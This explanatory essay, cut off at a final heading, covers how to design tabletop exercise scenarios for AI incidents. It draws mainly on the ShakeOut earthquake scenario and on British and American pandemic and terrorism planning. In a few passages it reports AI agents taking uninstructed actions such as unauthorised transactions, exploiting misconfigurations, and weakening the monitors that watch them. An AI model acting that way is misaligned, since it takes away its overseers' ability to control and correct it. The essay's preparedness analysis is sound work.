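# Designing Tabletop Exercise Scenarios for AI Incidents Whose Harms Cannot Yet Be Modelled

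## What an exercise scenario contains and why AI incidents are hard to script

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants say how they would respond to an invented emergency as it unfolds. Companies, public agencies and operators of critical services use these exercises to find out, before a real emergency, who would make which decisions and with what information. The scenario is a written account of the invented emergency's starting conditions, sequence of events and consequences. Designers can compute much of an earthquake scenario from physics and engineering. Nobody has a comparable model for incidents in which an AI system causes the harm, so designers need another basis for choosing an incident's size, speed and outcome.

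### From objectives to after-action report

Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through a crisis without operating any equipment. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) describes them taking roles such as chief security officer in a discussion that lasts a few hours, or a few days at most. Injects, which are pieces of new information that participants receive at set points, keep the discussion moving. An inject might be an e-mail or a news article about a data breach.

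In a full-scale drill, people carry out the actual response, such as evacuating a ward or switching to backup servers. Hands-on technical exercises come close to this. In NATO's Cyber Coalition, described in The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026), about 1,800 soldiers and civilians spent seven days defending virtual networks against a team of NATO hackers. They worked on a cyber range, an emulated computer environment in which attacks either succeed or fail. One of Ireland's two teams lost its virtual power grid for 10 or 15 minutes before regaining control.

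On a cyber range, the outcome of an attack depends on what the two sides do to the emulated systems, but in a tabletop exercise somebody has to decide the outcome, such as whether the power stays on. Deciding during play what follows from the participants' choices is called adjudication, and whoever does it needs some basis for the decision.

Planning starts well before that, with a purpose. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* reports that Howard Foard, who directs wargaming at the consultancy Booz Allen, asks clients why they want an exercise and wants measurable objectives. For executives, one objective might be to practise deciding whether to pay a ransom and whether an incident is serious enough to disclose. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, told Hurley that people end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" if they have no clear aim.

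*Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) summarises the later steps from the planning package of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. The organisation picks a planning team, which meets first to agree the concept and objectives, then again to lay out the format and scenario. Over several weeks, the team develops the exercise, holds midterm and final planning meetings, and invites the players. CISA suggests allowing at least three months for all this, and Hays and White say an outside firm usually charges $30,000 to $50,000. On the day, the facilitator sets the scene, releases injects and describes the results of participants' decisions. Afterwards the group holds a retrospective and writes an after-action report, which records what the exercise showed and what should change.

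Much smaller exercises exist, including some about AI. The facilitator guide in the Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) describes a one-hour exercise for three to five people, with ten minutes of briefing, ten of first discussion, thirty of injects and ten to agree on actions. In one of its scenarios, a customer-service chatbot starts giving misleading information. If a participant says "we would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where the organisation keeps it. If the discussion drifts to how the AI works, the facilitator steers it back to accountability. By the end, the group should have identified up to three governance problems and one to three actions it could realistically take in the next few months.

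Nobody needs to model anything for that hour, because the group would find the same gap in accountability whether the chatbot misled forty customers or four hundred. AI incidents become hard to script when the decision depends on a quantity, such as how many staff to call in or how many hours of backup power to buy.

### Parameters, consequences, story

Designing a scenario involves three different jobs, and a designer can easily do one well without noticing that another hasn't been done.

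Before play, the designers must settle the scenario's parameters, which are facts such as the time of day, the size of the event, how fast it spreads and how long it goes undetected. These choices largely determine the scenario's severity. A worst-case scenario is the most harmful outcome the designers consider possible. A below-worst-case scenario is deliberately less harmful but still large enough to overwhelm routine arrangements.

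Someone also has to work out what damage and disruption the starting event would cause. Any procedure for doing this is a consequence model, whether a physics simulation or a panel of experts giving their best guesses. Someone also has to write the story, which consists of the messages, headlines and telephone calls through which participants learn what has happened.

In a ransomware exercise that Hays and White present, the facilitator opens by announcing that no machine in the accounting department can log in and that a message demands payment in Bitcoin. This announcement is the story, and it is based on parameters such as the department affected and the date. The next few injects should be based on some working-out of which payments fail, when, and who notices.

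The story of an exercise is now easy to write. Hays and White gave ChatGPT one paragraph of instructions and got back the opening of an exercise about a phishing attack on a university, with ChatGPT as moderator. But a fluent opening doesn't make the later injects realistic. This is tolerable for ransomware, because designers can draw on real attacks. John Higginson of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Hurley that his team imitates the attackers active in a client's region. One project in the review by Vykopal and colleagues generated scenarios from a collection of published articles about cybersecurity incidents. A scenario about rogue AI agents can read just as smoothly with much less evidence from real incidents to support it.

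### What known dynamics means

A hazard has known dynamics when a tested model of how it develops can be used to compute its effects from its starting conditions. Earthquakes are the standard example. Scenario designers choose a fault, how much of its length slips, and how far it slips. Seismologists then compute the shaking at each place, based on how waves travel through rock and soil. Engineers combine the shaking with an inventory of buildings to estimate what share of each type would collapse or need repair. Designers followed these steps to build ShakeOut, a scenario for a large earthquake in southern California.

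The resulting figures have wide margins of error, and no one can say when the fault will slip. The method is still usable because each step can be checked against records of real earthquakes, so a critic who doubts the damage figure can point to the step that seems wrong.

In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance that defines the starting event for an AI scenario. The event is an "SI control incident", in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI, and an agent is an AI system that can act by itself in pursuit of a goal.) Loss of control is a narrower idea, an incident in which an AI system acts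 outside human direction and the people responsible cannot readily stop or correct it. An operator who shuts down an errant agent within a minute has had a control incident without losing control in this sense.

The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised contact with outsiders and the manipulation of physical machinery. So the starting event does not determine what kind of harm follows, let alone how much.

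### What designers lack for AI

Seismologists can estimate how often earthquakes of a given size occur because they have catalogues of past earthquakes and their magnitudes. The record of AI incidents is thin and depends on who was looking. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment organisation that serves US intelligence agencies, cites a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents, all taken from public media reports and so limited to what journalists noticed. The number of incidents from July to October 2026 is also uncertain. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that four leading AI companies had disclosed roughly 30 cases, while his own tally was over 80. The higher number deserves caution because he sells security services and compiled the tally himself. However, he cites a case that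 went undetected for 72 days, and such late discovery would make any early count too low. AI incidents also lack a shared magnitude scale, and NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores among the areas for future work.

Designers also have no law for how an AI incident spreads. Seismologists can calculate how shaking weakens with distance from the fault, but AI agents spread along permissions. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 pointed out that an agent may have access to many tools and connected services, so cutting off one machine may not stop it. For a single company with good records, a designer could trace which systems a given agent can reach. That would give the outer limit of the spread, but the designer would still know little about how much of that access the agent would use, or how fast,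 and the reachable systems will differ at the next company.

The link between cause and harm is also hard to script. The workshop participants noted that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce afterwards. Buildings of the same type collapse at different levels of shaking too, but engineers can estimate a probability of collapse because they have many damaged buildings to study. Nobody has equivalent probabilities for AI agents, and a rate measured on one model in one test may not hold for its successor. Responders also often cannot see why an agent acted as it did. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, warns that organisations may therefore fail to grasp how far an incident extends and suspend whole systems unnecessarily. A scenario would have to include the damage from this response as well as from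 the incident itself.

Finally, AI agents may react to what responders do, as a fault does not, so a fixed script fails at the first decision the agents might respond to. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". According to the TechRadar piece, agents have already weakened the monitors watching them.

Human attackers also adapt, and cybersecurity exercises have handled them for years. Cyber Coalition, for example, has hackers play the enemy, so skilled people stand in for other skilled people. But someone playing a large group of AI agents has to guess at their aims, coordination and pace. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from participants at the NIST workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. A facilitator can pause the clock while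 people at the table talk, but then has to decide how much the agents did in the meantime.

This situation is called deep uncertainty, which means experts cannot agree on how to model events or how likely the outcomes are.

### Which parts can be modelled

Some parts of an AI incident can still be predicted. Suppose that AI agents interfere with a power grid or a payments network. Once a given set of substations is down, the grid operator can work out who loses supply, and a hospital knows how long its generators will run. A bank can estimate which payments will miss their deadline after a four-hour outage. Power cuts and payments outages have happened many times, from many causes, and their later stages do not depend much on who or what started them. Cyber Coalition's planners knew enough to give national teams digital versions of their own countries to defend. But there is no tested account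 of the AI behaviour that would start such an outage.

The parts of a scenario that designers can model depend on inputs from the parts they can't. Suppose a hospital has fuel for 48 hours. Designers can work out that it would get through a six-hour power cut but might have to move patients during a 72-hour one. To choose between the two, they have to assume whether the AI agents are still interfering while engineers try to restore power, and how many sites the agents disrupt at once. Records of past repairs help only if the cause of the outage has stopped. A designer can reasonably set the outage at 72 hours and work out all the effects that follow, as long as nobody later cites that figure as a finding.

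### Why the question is practical now

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by the news site Axios on 9 October 2026, Maria Curi (2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They expected a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack, that would cut off financial services, internet connections or even power and water. Many industry insiders told her they thought a major event would come within six to twelve months.

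The planning the report describes was for the public and political revolt after an incident. It consisted mainly of educating members of Congress, which is different from rehearsing an operational response. Only OpenAI confirmed on the record that it runs preparedness exercises, and its spokesperson said the company does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The insiders' estimate of six to twelve months is also a belief, not a figure based on recorded frequencies. Even so, executives have evidently settled on a rough picture of the event, and because it shapes what companies tell legislators, others should be able to inspect the reasons for it.

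A week after Curi's report, NIST, NSA and CISA likewise advised organisations that train or test highly capable agents to run drills and simulations of control incidents. They also recommended a policy of intended responses to "defined scenarios", which requires someone to write the scenarios first. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report on the agency's May workshop. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the participants' recommendations cover tabletop exercises on AI-agent failures. Who should take part in such exercises is unsettled. The TechRadar author objects that the October guidance is written mainly for AI developers, although by his count about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party.

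Designers can produce a scenario under these conditions in four ways. They can work out one scenario in full, as the ShakeOut team did, and defend each assumption in it. They can write many scenarios that differ along stated dimensions, so that the exercise depends less on any single guess. They can derive the consequences beforehand through hazard analysis and experts' estimates of loss. Or they can leave the consequences open for facilitators and participants to decide during play. A paper in the review by Vykopal and colleagues comes close to this last approach. It argues that participants should bring their own unsolved problems and make them manageable during the exercise, work the designer usually does during planning.

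## One scenario worked out in full, the ShakeOut earthquake

The ShakeOut Scenario describes an invented magnitude 7.8 earthquake that strikes southern California at 10 a.m. on Thursday 13 November 2008. The US Geological Survey (USGS) and its Californian counterpart published it about six months before that date, as the basis for a statewide emergency exercise called Golden Guardian. More than 300 people contributed, including geologists, structural engineers, water managers, fire chiefs and bankers. *The ShakeOut Scenario* (Jones, Bernknopf and colleagues, 2008) explains nearly every choice the team made, including several its experts were unsure about. It is the fullest example of the view that designers should build one credible event and trace its consequences to the end.

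The project grew out of workshops at which hazard scientists asked local officials and emergency managers what information they needed. The officials and managers most wanted scenarios that put numbers on the consequences of a disaster. The scientists also wanted to correct many Californians' assumption that, having come through the magnitude 6.7 Northridge earthquake in 1994, they would come through the next one too. An earthquake of ShakeOut's size would shake buildings for nearly two minutes, compared with 7 to 15 seconds for Northridge. It would also damage such a wide area that neighbouring towns, which had helped Los Angeles in 1994, would need help themselves.

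### Choosing the earthquake

The team required a scientifically plausible earthquake that was large enough, and close enough to where people live, to cause long-term harm across the region. It also had to be likely enough that nobody would dismiss it as rare or extreme.

Southern California has more than 300 faults that could produce a damaging earthquake. A few could produce one of magnitude 7.8 or greater, but large earthquakes on those faults are thousands of years apart. The southern San Andreas Fault, by contrast, has produced an earthquake of ShakeOut's size every 150 years on average, with gaps ranging from 45 years to more than 300. It is also among the best-studied faults in the world, so the team had plenty of data for the later steps.

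Next the team had to decide how much of the fault would break, because a longer break makes a larger but rarer earthquake. Specialists debated this at workshops in late 2006 and early 2007. They put the southeastern end of the rupture at Bombay Beach, on the Salton Sea. Beyond that point the fault creeps, meaning its two sides slide slowly past each other, so a rupture would probably not continue. The section next to Bombay Beach had not broken since about 1680 and had stored up a lot of strain. The other likely starting point was Parkfield, in central California, but the team ruled it out because the great earthquake of 1857 had released strain there.

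The northwestern end was harder to place. The ground at Cow Springs shifted by 7 to 7.5 metres in 1857, but it seems to have shifted much less to the southeast, so more strain should remain there. The specialists ended the scenario's rupture at Lake Hughes, just short of Cow Springs and about 300 km from Bombay Beach. They said they didn't know exactly where the 1857 rupture had stopped, or whether a new one would stop in the same place.

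They also disagreed about whether a rupture could get through San Gorgonio Pass, where the fault has a complicated structure. Most thought it could, though some of them relied on computer simulations that considerably simplified the fault, representing it as a few flat, vertical pieces. This judgement mattered a great deal because a rupture confined to the section south of the pass would have a magnitude of only about 7.1. After the team had chosen the endpoints, it found that they closely matched an earthquake that other researchers had proposed for about 1480, which gave the choice some support.

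The direction of the rupture also strongly affected shaking in Los Angeles, because shaking is strongest in the direction a rupture travels. The scenario's rupture starts at Bombay Beach and runs northwest, which sends much of its energy towards the city. The team also simulated a rupture that started near the pass and spread both ways, which produced significantly weaker shaking in Los Angeles, and one that ran southeast from Lake Hughes, which showed little or no focusing. They kept the Bombay Beach start because it fitted the stored strain best. Critics who suspect that the team chose it for dramatic effect can check that reason against the geological evidence.

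### From slip rate to shaking

Slip is the distance by which the two sides of a fault move past each other in an earthquake. The Earth's plates keep moving while a fault is stuck, so the fault builds up a backlog of movement. The team assumed that the scenario earthquake would release, on each section, all the movement that had built up since that section last broke. The calculation is then a single multiplication:

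slip = slip rate × years since the last rupture

On the section from Lake Hughes to Cajon Pass, the slip rate is 28 mm a year and the last rupture was about 150 years earlier. The slip is therefore 28 × 150 = 4,200 mm, or 4.2 m. Geologists give the rate an error of 7 mm a year either way. At 21 mm a year the slip would be 3.15 m, and at 35 mm a year it would be 5.25 m. The same calculation for the whole rupture, using the rates and dates that Jones and colleagues list, gives these values:

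| Section, from northwest to southeast | Slip rate (mm a year) | Years since last rupture | Slip (m) | Range from the stated error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Hughes to Cajon Pass | 28 ± 7 | 150 | 4.20 | 3.15 to 5.25 |
| Cajon Pass to Highway 18 | 22 ± 6 | 195 | 4.29 | 3.12 to 5.46 |
| Highway 18 to Millard Canyon | 16 ± 3 | 195 | 3.12 | 2.54 to 3.71 |
| Millard Canyon to Biskra Palms | 10 ± 3 | 327 | 3.27 | 2.29 to 4.25 |
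| Biskra Palms to Bombay Beach | 20 ± 3 | 327 | 6.54 | 5.56 to 7.52 |

The section nearest Bombay Beach slips furthest because it has gone 327 years without a rupture, although it does not have the fastest slip rate. Errors of this size have little effect on the magnitude, which rises with the logarithm of the broken area multiplied by the slip. If the slip were a quarter larger or smaller along the whole fault, the magnitude would change by less than 0.1. The ranges cover the error in the slip rate, but not the uncertainty about when each section last broke or about the assumption that an earthquake releases all the slip built up since the last one.

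Real faults slip unevenly, so the team couldn't use these five blocks of uniform slip unchanged. If a long section moved as one piece in the simulation, its waves would reinforce each other and produce stronger shaking than a real earthquake would. The team therefore added random variation to the slip over distances shorter than 30 km. In a few places, slip now reached about 16 m, roughly four times the average. The variation was meant to make the rupture behave realistically, not to show how uncertain the geologists were.

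The ShakeOut team based its slip pattern on what geologists knew about the San Andreas itself. Other researchers had taken a shortcut by copying the slip pattern of a real earthquake, such as the 2002 Denali Fault earthquake in Alaska, onto the San Andreas.

To compute the shaking, seismologists needed only this rupture and a model of the rock and sediment under southern California. *Broadband Ground Motion Simulations for a Mw 7.8 Southern San Andreas Earthquake* (Graves, Aagaard and Hudnut, 2007) describes one such simulation. It represented a 450 km long block of the Earth's crust with 2.33 billion points, ran for 24 hours on 520 processors, and produced a record of the ground's movement at 25,500 places.

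Four teams modelled the shaking independently with different computer codes. All found very strong shaking near the fault, damaging shaking over about 10,000 square kilometres, and pockets of long, violent shaking in places such as East Los Angeles. A team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, used a different model of the crust, and its pattern for Los Angeles differed noticeably from the others, but the results were generally within a factor of two of each other. Different crust models might be expected to produce about that much variation. When Graves and colleagues compared two crust models on a small earthquake, the peak shaking in some basins differed by 30 to 50 per cent.

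However, all four teams began with the same rupture. Their agreement is good evidence that they calculated the waves correctly, but it is not evidence of whether the rupture should have stopped at Lake Hughes.

The seismologists also compared one set of results with standard formulas based on recordings of past earthquakes. The averages fell within the normal variation between earthquakes, but the simulation produced more slow, rolling motion than the formulas predicted, the kind that endangers tall buildings.

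### From shaking to damage

HAZUS, a loss-estimation program developed for the US emergency agency FEMA, estimated the damage from the shaking. The program grades damage from slight to complete for each census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood. It then estimates repair costs, injuries and the number of people who lose their homes.

*HAZUS Enhancements and Implementation for the ShakeOut Scenario Earthquake* (Seligson, 2008) describes the many local corrections the program needed. For Los Angeles County, its standard data had 40 per cent less commercial and industrial floor space than the tax assessor's records. The program also assumed that every building was low-rise, so two structural engineers with decades of local experience helped to correct the mix of buildings. The single standard set of assumptions about construction types was replaced with 24 sets.

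Seligson then tested the program on the Northridge earthquake. After she adjusted its figures for building values and for how much lost business firms later recover, its estimate came within 4 per cent of the known building-related losses. This evidence is limited, because she knew the actual losses when she made the adjustments and Northridge was a much smaller earthquake. It still shows that the program can reproduce the cost of a real earthquake in the same region.

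The HAZUS program estimated the extra losses from landslides and liquefaction, in which shaking makes wet ground behave like a liquid, at about $13 billion. The team's geologists thought this was unreasonably high and declined to report the figure as reliable. They gave four possible reasons for the high estimate, including that the program seemed to count nearly every affected building as a total loss.

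For subjects that HAZUS handled badly or not at all, the team turned to specialists. Sources count these extra studies differently. Jones and colleagues list 19 items, made up of 13 special studies and 6 expert panels. *The ShakeOut scenario*, a later journal article (Porter, Jones and colleagues, 2011), counts 18 special studies. It probably combines studies and panels, although that would give 19.

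A special study usually took a few days, and a panel usually met for about four hours. The panels mainly covered public services that several organisations run together, such as water and electricity, and consisted of the engineers and operators who ran those services. The organisers showed the panellists the expected shaking and the damage that others had already estimated for connected systems. They then asked for a realistic account of the damage, the loss of service and the repairs, along with measures that would reduce the harm.

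Cajon Pass, where a highway, railways, pipelines and power lines all cross the fault close together, shows why it helped to pass on earlier results. In the scenario, two gas pipelines break there and explode. Petrol from a third pipeline feeds the fire, which brings down the power lines overhead. Repair crews take hours to arrive because of the fire, the traffic and the damaged road, a delay that an engineer who considered only the pipelines would have had no reason to expect. The experts argued about what would ignite the gas, since the power lines might already be dead by then, but they kept the explosion because it could start in many other ways.

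The experts had the least evidence about tall steel-framed buildings from before 1994. After the Northridge earthquake that year, engineers found cracks in the welds of such buildings, which they had thought were among the safest in an earthquake. No earthquake as large as ShakeOut had struck near a big city since these buildings became common. A team at the California Institute of Technology analysed how the buildings would respond and recommended planning for eight collapses. A review panel of structural engineers agreed that collapses were credible but would only give the number as "1 or more". The scenario has five, which Jones and colleagues present as an assumption for the exercise, without a calculation. They placed the five imaginary towers in car parks, baseball fields and other empty sites so that nobody would take the scenario as a judgement of a real building.

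Finally, the team merged the specialists' results with those from HAZUS. It kept the HAZUS figure where the two broadly agreed and added to it where a specialist had found a large loss missing from the HAZUS results. The standard for agreement was loose. The HAZUS results implied that about 500 old brick buildings would be beyond economic repair and the specialist estimated 900, which the team accepted as agreement on the order of magnitude. The additions came to $69 billion of property damage, including $65 billion from fire.

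### The hour, the wind and the aftershocks

The designers also had to choose some parameters that no study could settle. They set the earthquake on the date of the exercise, at 10 a.m. on a working day. The hour affects who is hurt or killed, and where. At 10 a.m., about 1,000 people are in a typical high-rise, and those at home are mostly elderly people or parents with young children. At 3 a.m., most office towers would be nearly empty and the houses full.

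The weather matters most for fire. The scenario assumes a dry, breezy November day without Santa Ana winds, the strong, dry winds that blow from the inland deserts towards the coast and can drive a fire through whole neighbourhoods. Even so, its fire specialist estimated that about 1,600 fires would need a fire engine, 1,200 of them would be too large for the first crew to contain, and some would merge and destroy hundreds of city blocks.

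He put the damage to buildings at between $40 billion and $100 billion, and the team used the lowest figure. Using the highest would have raised the scenario's total loss from $213 billion to $273 billion. The low figure and the assumption about the wind both fit the decision to stop short of the worst case, which *The ShakeOut Earthquake Scenario* (Perry, Cox and colleagues, 2008) states openly. The public announcement, *Disaster earthquake scenario unveiled for Southern California* (PreventionWeb, 2008), gives the wind assumption in the same sentence as the fire losses.

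Scientists do not agree on why aftershocks happen, but they know from experience how often they occur, how large they tend to be and how they die away. Karen Felzer, one of the scenario's contributors, used these patterns to generate ten random sequences for the first week, in which each aftershock could set off others. The sequences varied widely. In one, the largest aftershock was magnitude 6.4. Another included a magnitude 7.7, almost as large as the main earthquake, and in a third the largest aftershock struck near Sacramento, far to the north.

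The designers chose aftershock sequence number 10 for the exercise. It has a magnitude 7.0 aftershock 33 minutes after the main earthquake and a magnitude 7.2 about 17 hours after it, along the foothills northeast of Los Angeles. Felzer calls the sequence one of the most damaging of the ten and suggests that the larger aftershock might add 20 to 30 per cent to the deaths and losses. Nobody worked out that damage in detail, and the published totals leave it out, so participants faced a somewhat worse week than those totals describe.

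A designer who invents an aftershock can be accused of choosing whatever suits the plot. Because these sequences were drawn at random, anyone can compare the chosen one with the other nine to see how severe it is.

### How the totals add up

The scenario's death toll is the sum of four estimates. Shaking damage to ordinary buildings kills 260 people, the five collapsed towers kill 439, fires kill 916 and transport accidents kill 164. The total is 1,779, which the report gives as 1,780 in one place and about 1,800 in others.

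About three-quarters of these deaths come from the fires and the towers, where the evidence was weakest. Nobody had data on deaths in collapsed steel towers, so the ShakeOut team used death rates from concrete buildings of five to ten storeys that collapsed in Turkey in 1999. If deaths rise in proportion to the number of towers that collapse, the eight collapses that the Caltech team recommended would raise the total to about 2,040, and a single collapse would lower it to about 1,430. The ShakeOut team estimated fire deaths from the share of ordinary American house fires that kill or injure someone. Only the 260 deaths from ordinary building damage come from HAZUS, adjusted using data from earlier Californian earthquakes.

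The economic loss of $213.3 billion consists of $112.7 billion in property damage, $96.2 billion in business interruption and $4.4 billion for traffic delays and relocation. Economists estimated the business interruption with an input-output model, which records what each industry buys from the others, so that when a factory closes, its suppliers' losses count too. The largest single cause of interruption was lack of water, which accounted for $50 billion. Some communities near the fault would have no piped supply for up to six months.

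Three years later Porter and colleagues published revised figures for an earthquake of the same magnitude on the same fault. Deaths stayed at 1,800, and injuries needing emergency care rose from about 50,000 to 53,000. The total loss, a figure that newspapers and officials had quoted widely, fell by about a tenth to $191 billion. This seems to be mostly because economists judged the effects of water outages differently. The new estimate of business lost through those outages was $24 billion, less than half the earlier one, and that drop is larger than the fall in the total.

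### The case for a story without probabilities

Jones and colleagues examined one earthquake that was large enough and likely enough to cause a catastrophe within a lifetime, rather than covering every fault, every size of earthquake and the likelihood of each, as a full risk assessment would. They say they are not predicting this earthquake and don't need to, because working through its effects helps people prepare for others. Graves and colleagues likewise treat the probability of the hazard as one for the purposes of the scenario.

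Working out a single earthquake in detail helps with practical planning. A water manager deciding how many repair clamps to stock needs to know how many pipes will break and where. An average over thousands of possible earthquakes would give her the expected number of breaks per year, which doesn't help when an earthquake happens. An average also wouldn't have shown that the fire at Cajon Pass delays the people who repair the pipeline.

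In a later talk, *ShakeOut Scenario 20 years Later*, chief scientist Lucile Jones argues that people respond to risk with both feelings and analysis, and that a story reaches both. Her advice to others includes "Don't use probabilities", and she also recommends involving stakeholders in estimating the losses and keeping disputes among the experts internal. Whether the approach changed what Californians did is a separate question, as is what the planned ShakeOut 2.0 should improve.

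The exercise gave participants a single number of collapsed towers, five, but the technical report also printed the disagreement behind that number, which included a recommendation of eight and a minimum of one. Designers of an AI scenario would do well to copy both practices. Participants can't respond to a range, but people who later use the scenario to argue for spending or legislation ought to know how far apart the experts were.

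The designers also relied on probability more than the slogan suggests. They left it out of the story but used it to choose the earthquake. They preferred the San Andreas only because it ruptures about every 150 years, while the other faults they considered go thousands of years between ruptures. Without the record of past ruptures, they could still have described a magnitude 7.8 earthquake vividly, but they would have had a much weaker answer to anyone who called it far-fetched.

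A single scenario can also teach the wrong lesson. The ports and main airport of Los Angeles are almost undamaged in ShakeOut because they are far from the fault. Port managers who trained only on this scenario would prepare for closed railways but might overlook broken cranes, which other earthquakes in the region could well cause. Jones and colleagues warn about this and list four unsuitable uses of the scenario: deciding where to live or work, concluding that one has no earthquake problem, changing building codes, and judging whether a protective measure is worth its cost.

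Judging cost-effectiveness is on the list because it depends on how often the earthquake happens. Suppose that strengthening a building would prevent $10 million of damage in the ShakeOut earthquake. The work saves about $67,000 a year if such an earthquake comes every 150 years on average, but only about $3,300 a year if it comes every 3,000 years. The scenario provides the $10 million figure but, by design, no frequency, so the owner cannot use it alone to decide whether to pay for the work. A single scenario is similarly insufficient for setting building codes, which have to protect against all the earthquakes a site may experience.

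The authors approve uses such as training emergency responders, running drills, urban planning, setting priorities for preparedness, and finding weaknesses where one system depends on another. The boundary between these and other uses isn't always sharp, because a city that sets priorities is already comparing what different measures would achieve, and someone will eventually ask what they cost.

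### Which steps needed physics

AI has no counterpart to the slip calculation or the wave simulations, but much of ShakeOut came from expert judgement or simple choices. The table sorts the steps by what they relied on.

| Step in ShakeOut | What it relied on | Could it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for choosing the event | Judgement, with a record of past earthquakes for likelihood | Plausibility and scale, yes; likelihood only as opinion |
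| Endpoints and direction of the rupture | Judgement about geological evidence | The procedure, yes; the evidence would be thinner |
| Slip and ground shaking | Physics and measurements | No |
| Damage to ordinary buildings | Engineering, checked against past damage | No |
| Aftershocks | Statistical patterns in past earthquakes | Only with a much better record of incidents |
| Number of collapsed towers | An assumption between two expert opinions | Yes |
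| Utility outages and repair times | Operators' judgement, given damage to other systems | Yes |
| Date, hour and wind | The designers' choice | Yes |
| Deaths and economic losses | Rates from past events and an economic model | Partly, once someone has fixed the outages |

The panels look like the most useful part to borrow. They were cheap, they drew on people who run the systems, and each started from what earlier groups had found. Grid operators could hold similar panels about a power cut started by an AI agent.

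The experts in ShakeOut, however, could base their judgements on physical modelling. Before the water managers gave their views, they had a map of how hard the ground would shake at each of their pumping stations. The map limited how far they could reasonably disagree, and it meant that the electricity panel was picturing the same earthquake. The designers of an AI scenario would have to assume the equivalent of that map, so the operators' answers would be only as reliable as the assumption.

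An AI team could at least find out how much depends on that assumption by borrowing a method from the ground-motion work. It could give several groups the same starting event, have each work out separately what the AI agents would do next, and compare the results. ShakeOut's four teams generally came within a factor of two of each other. If the AI groups differed by a factor of fifty, the team would have a strong reason not to build the exercise on any one group's account.

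## Many scenarios spread across declared dimensions

If expert groups disagree widely about what AI agents would do next, a designer who builds the exercise on one group's account has no good reply to anyone who prefers another. A rival view is that designers should instead write a set of scenarios that covers the range of possibilities, declare in advance how the scenarios differ, and look for preparations that would help in most of them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI emergencies. Much of the idea's appeal comes from what happened to two governments that planned around narrower sets of scenarios.

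### What British and American planners left out

From 2005 until the eve of the COVID-19 pandemic, British risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, found that the assessments contained only two scenarios for infectious disease. Each was a "reasonable worst case", meaning a challenging but plausible version of the risk. In the 2019 assessment, pandemic influenza kills 820,000 people and a new disease other than influenza kills 200. Sorting the two scenarios by disease and scale shows what was missing:

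| | Limited outbreak | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | No scenario | 820,000 deaths |
| Another disease | 200 deaths | No scenario |

COVID-19 belonged in the empty cell at the bottom right. Officials had based the 200 deaths on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003 and assumed that basic contact tracing would control such a disease. The influenza scenario assumed no countermeasures. So the planners had considered contact tracing for an outbreak of about 2,000 cases, but not for a pandemic. Hallett calls the missing scenario a fundamental error, because the outbreaks of SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

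It was reasonable to worry about influenza, which experts throughout the Western world considered the greatest large-scale health emergency, and Hallett agrees that it still is. The mistake was to plan as if every pandemic would resemble it. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments, told the inquiry that her unit didn't realistically have the capacity to prepare several pandemic scenarios, and that the system relied on building capabilities and adapting them rapidly when something happened. Limited capacity is a serious objection to any method that needs many scenarios. The reliance on adaptation is a less convincing objection, because planners who never imagine a need for mass contact tracing have no reason to build anything that could be adapted to it.

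The government also rehearsed its main scenario. In *Lloyd*, a news report for the local-government magazine The MJ, Peters describes Exercise Cygnus, held in 2016, as a three-day dry run for a mass outbreak of deadly influenza. Its conclusion was that Britain could not cope with the "extreme demands of a severe pandemic", according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, which adds that the inquiry warned that no lessons were learnt. Peters reports evidence to the inquiry that the lessons were kept secret from local government. The influenza exercise had therefore exposed a weakness that also mattered for Covid. A wider set of scenarios might have raised the question of mass testing, but would not have made anyone act on the answer.

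A set of many scenarios can still be lopsided. Mengesha and colleagues count 12 about terrorism among the 15 National Planning Scenarios, which the US Department of Homeland Security used from the mid-2000s. *HSPD-8* (2005), an official chart, shows how the scenarios fed into a list of tasks that responders might have to perform, and then into the Target Capabilities List, which set out what federal, state and local bodies should be able to do. The list had 36 capability areas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Preparedness System*. The scenarios also became the foundation of an exercise programme, according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process*. A capability that none of the scenarios called for would therefore be missing from the list, and no exercise would reveal the gap.

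Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), published after a hurricane devastated the Gulf Coast, reports that many local fire, police and health workers told federal auditors that the government's programmes focused too heavily on terrorism and too little on natural disasters such as floods. Their complaint covered the department's policies in general, so it doesn't prove that the scenarios caused the imbalance. A law of October 2006, reproduced by GovInfo, provided for planning scenarios that reflect the relative risk of all hazards. For a later assessment, FEMA (2020) began with 59 threats and hazards and consulted experts to choose the nine scenarios that would most challenge the country's capabilities.

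### Choosing a response without choosing a future

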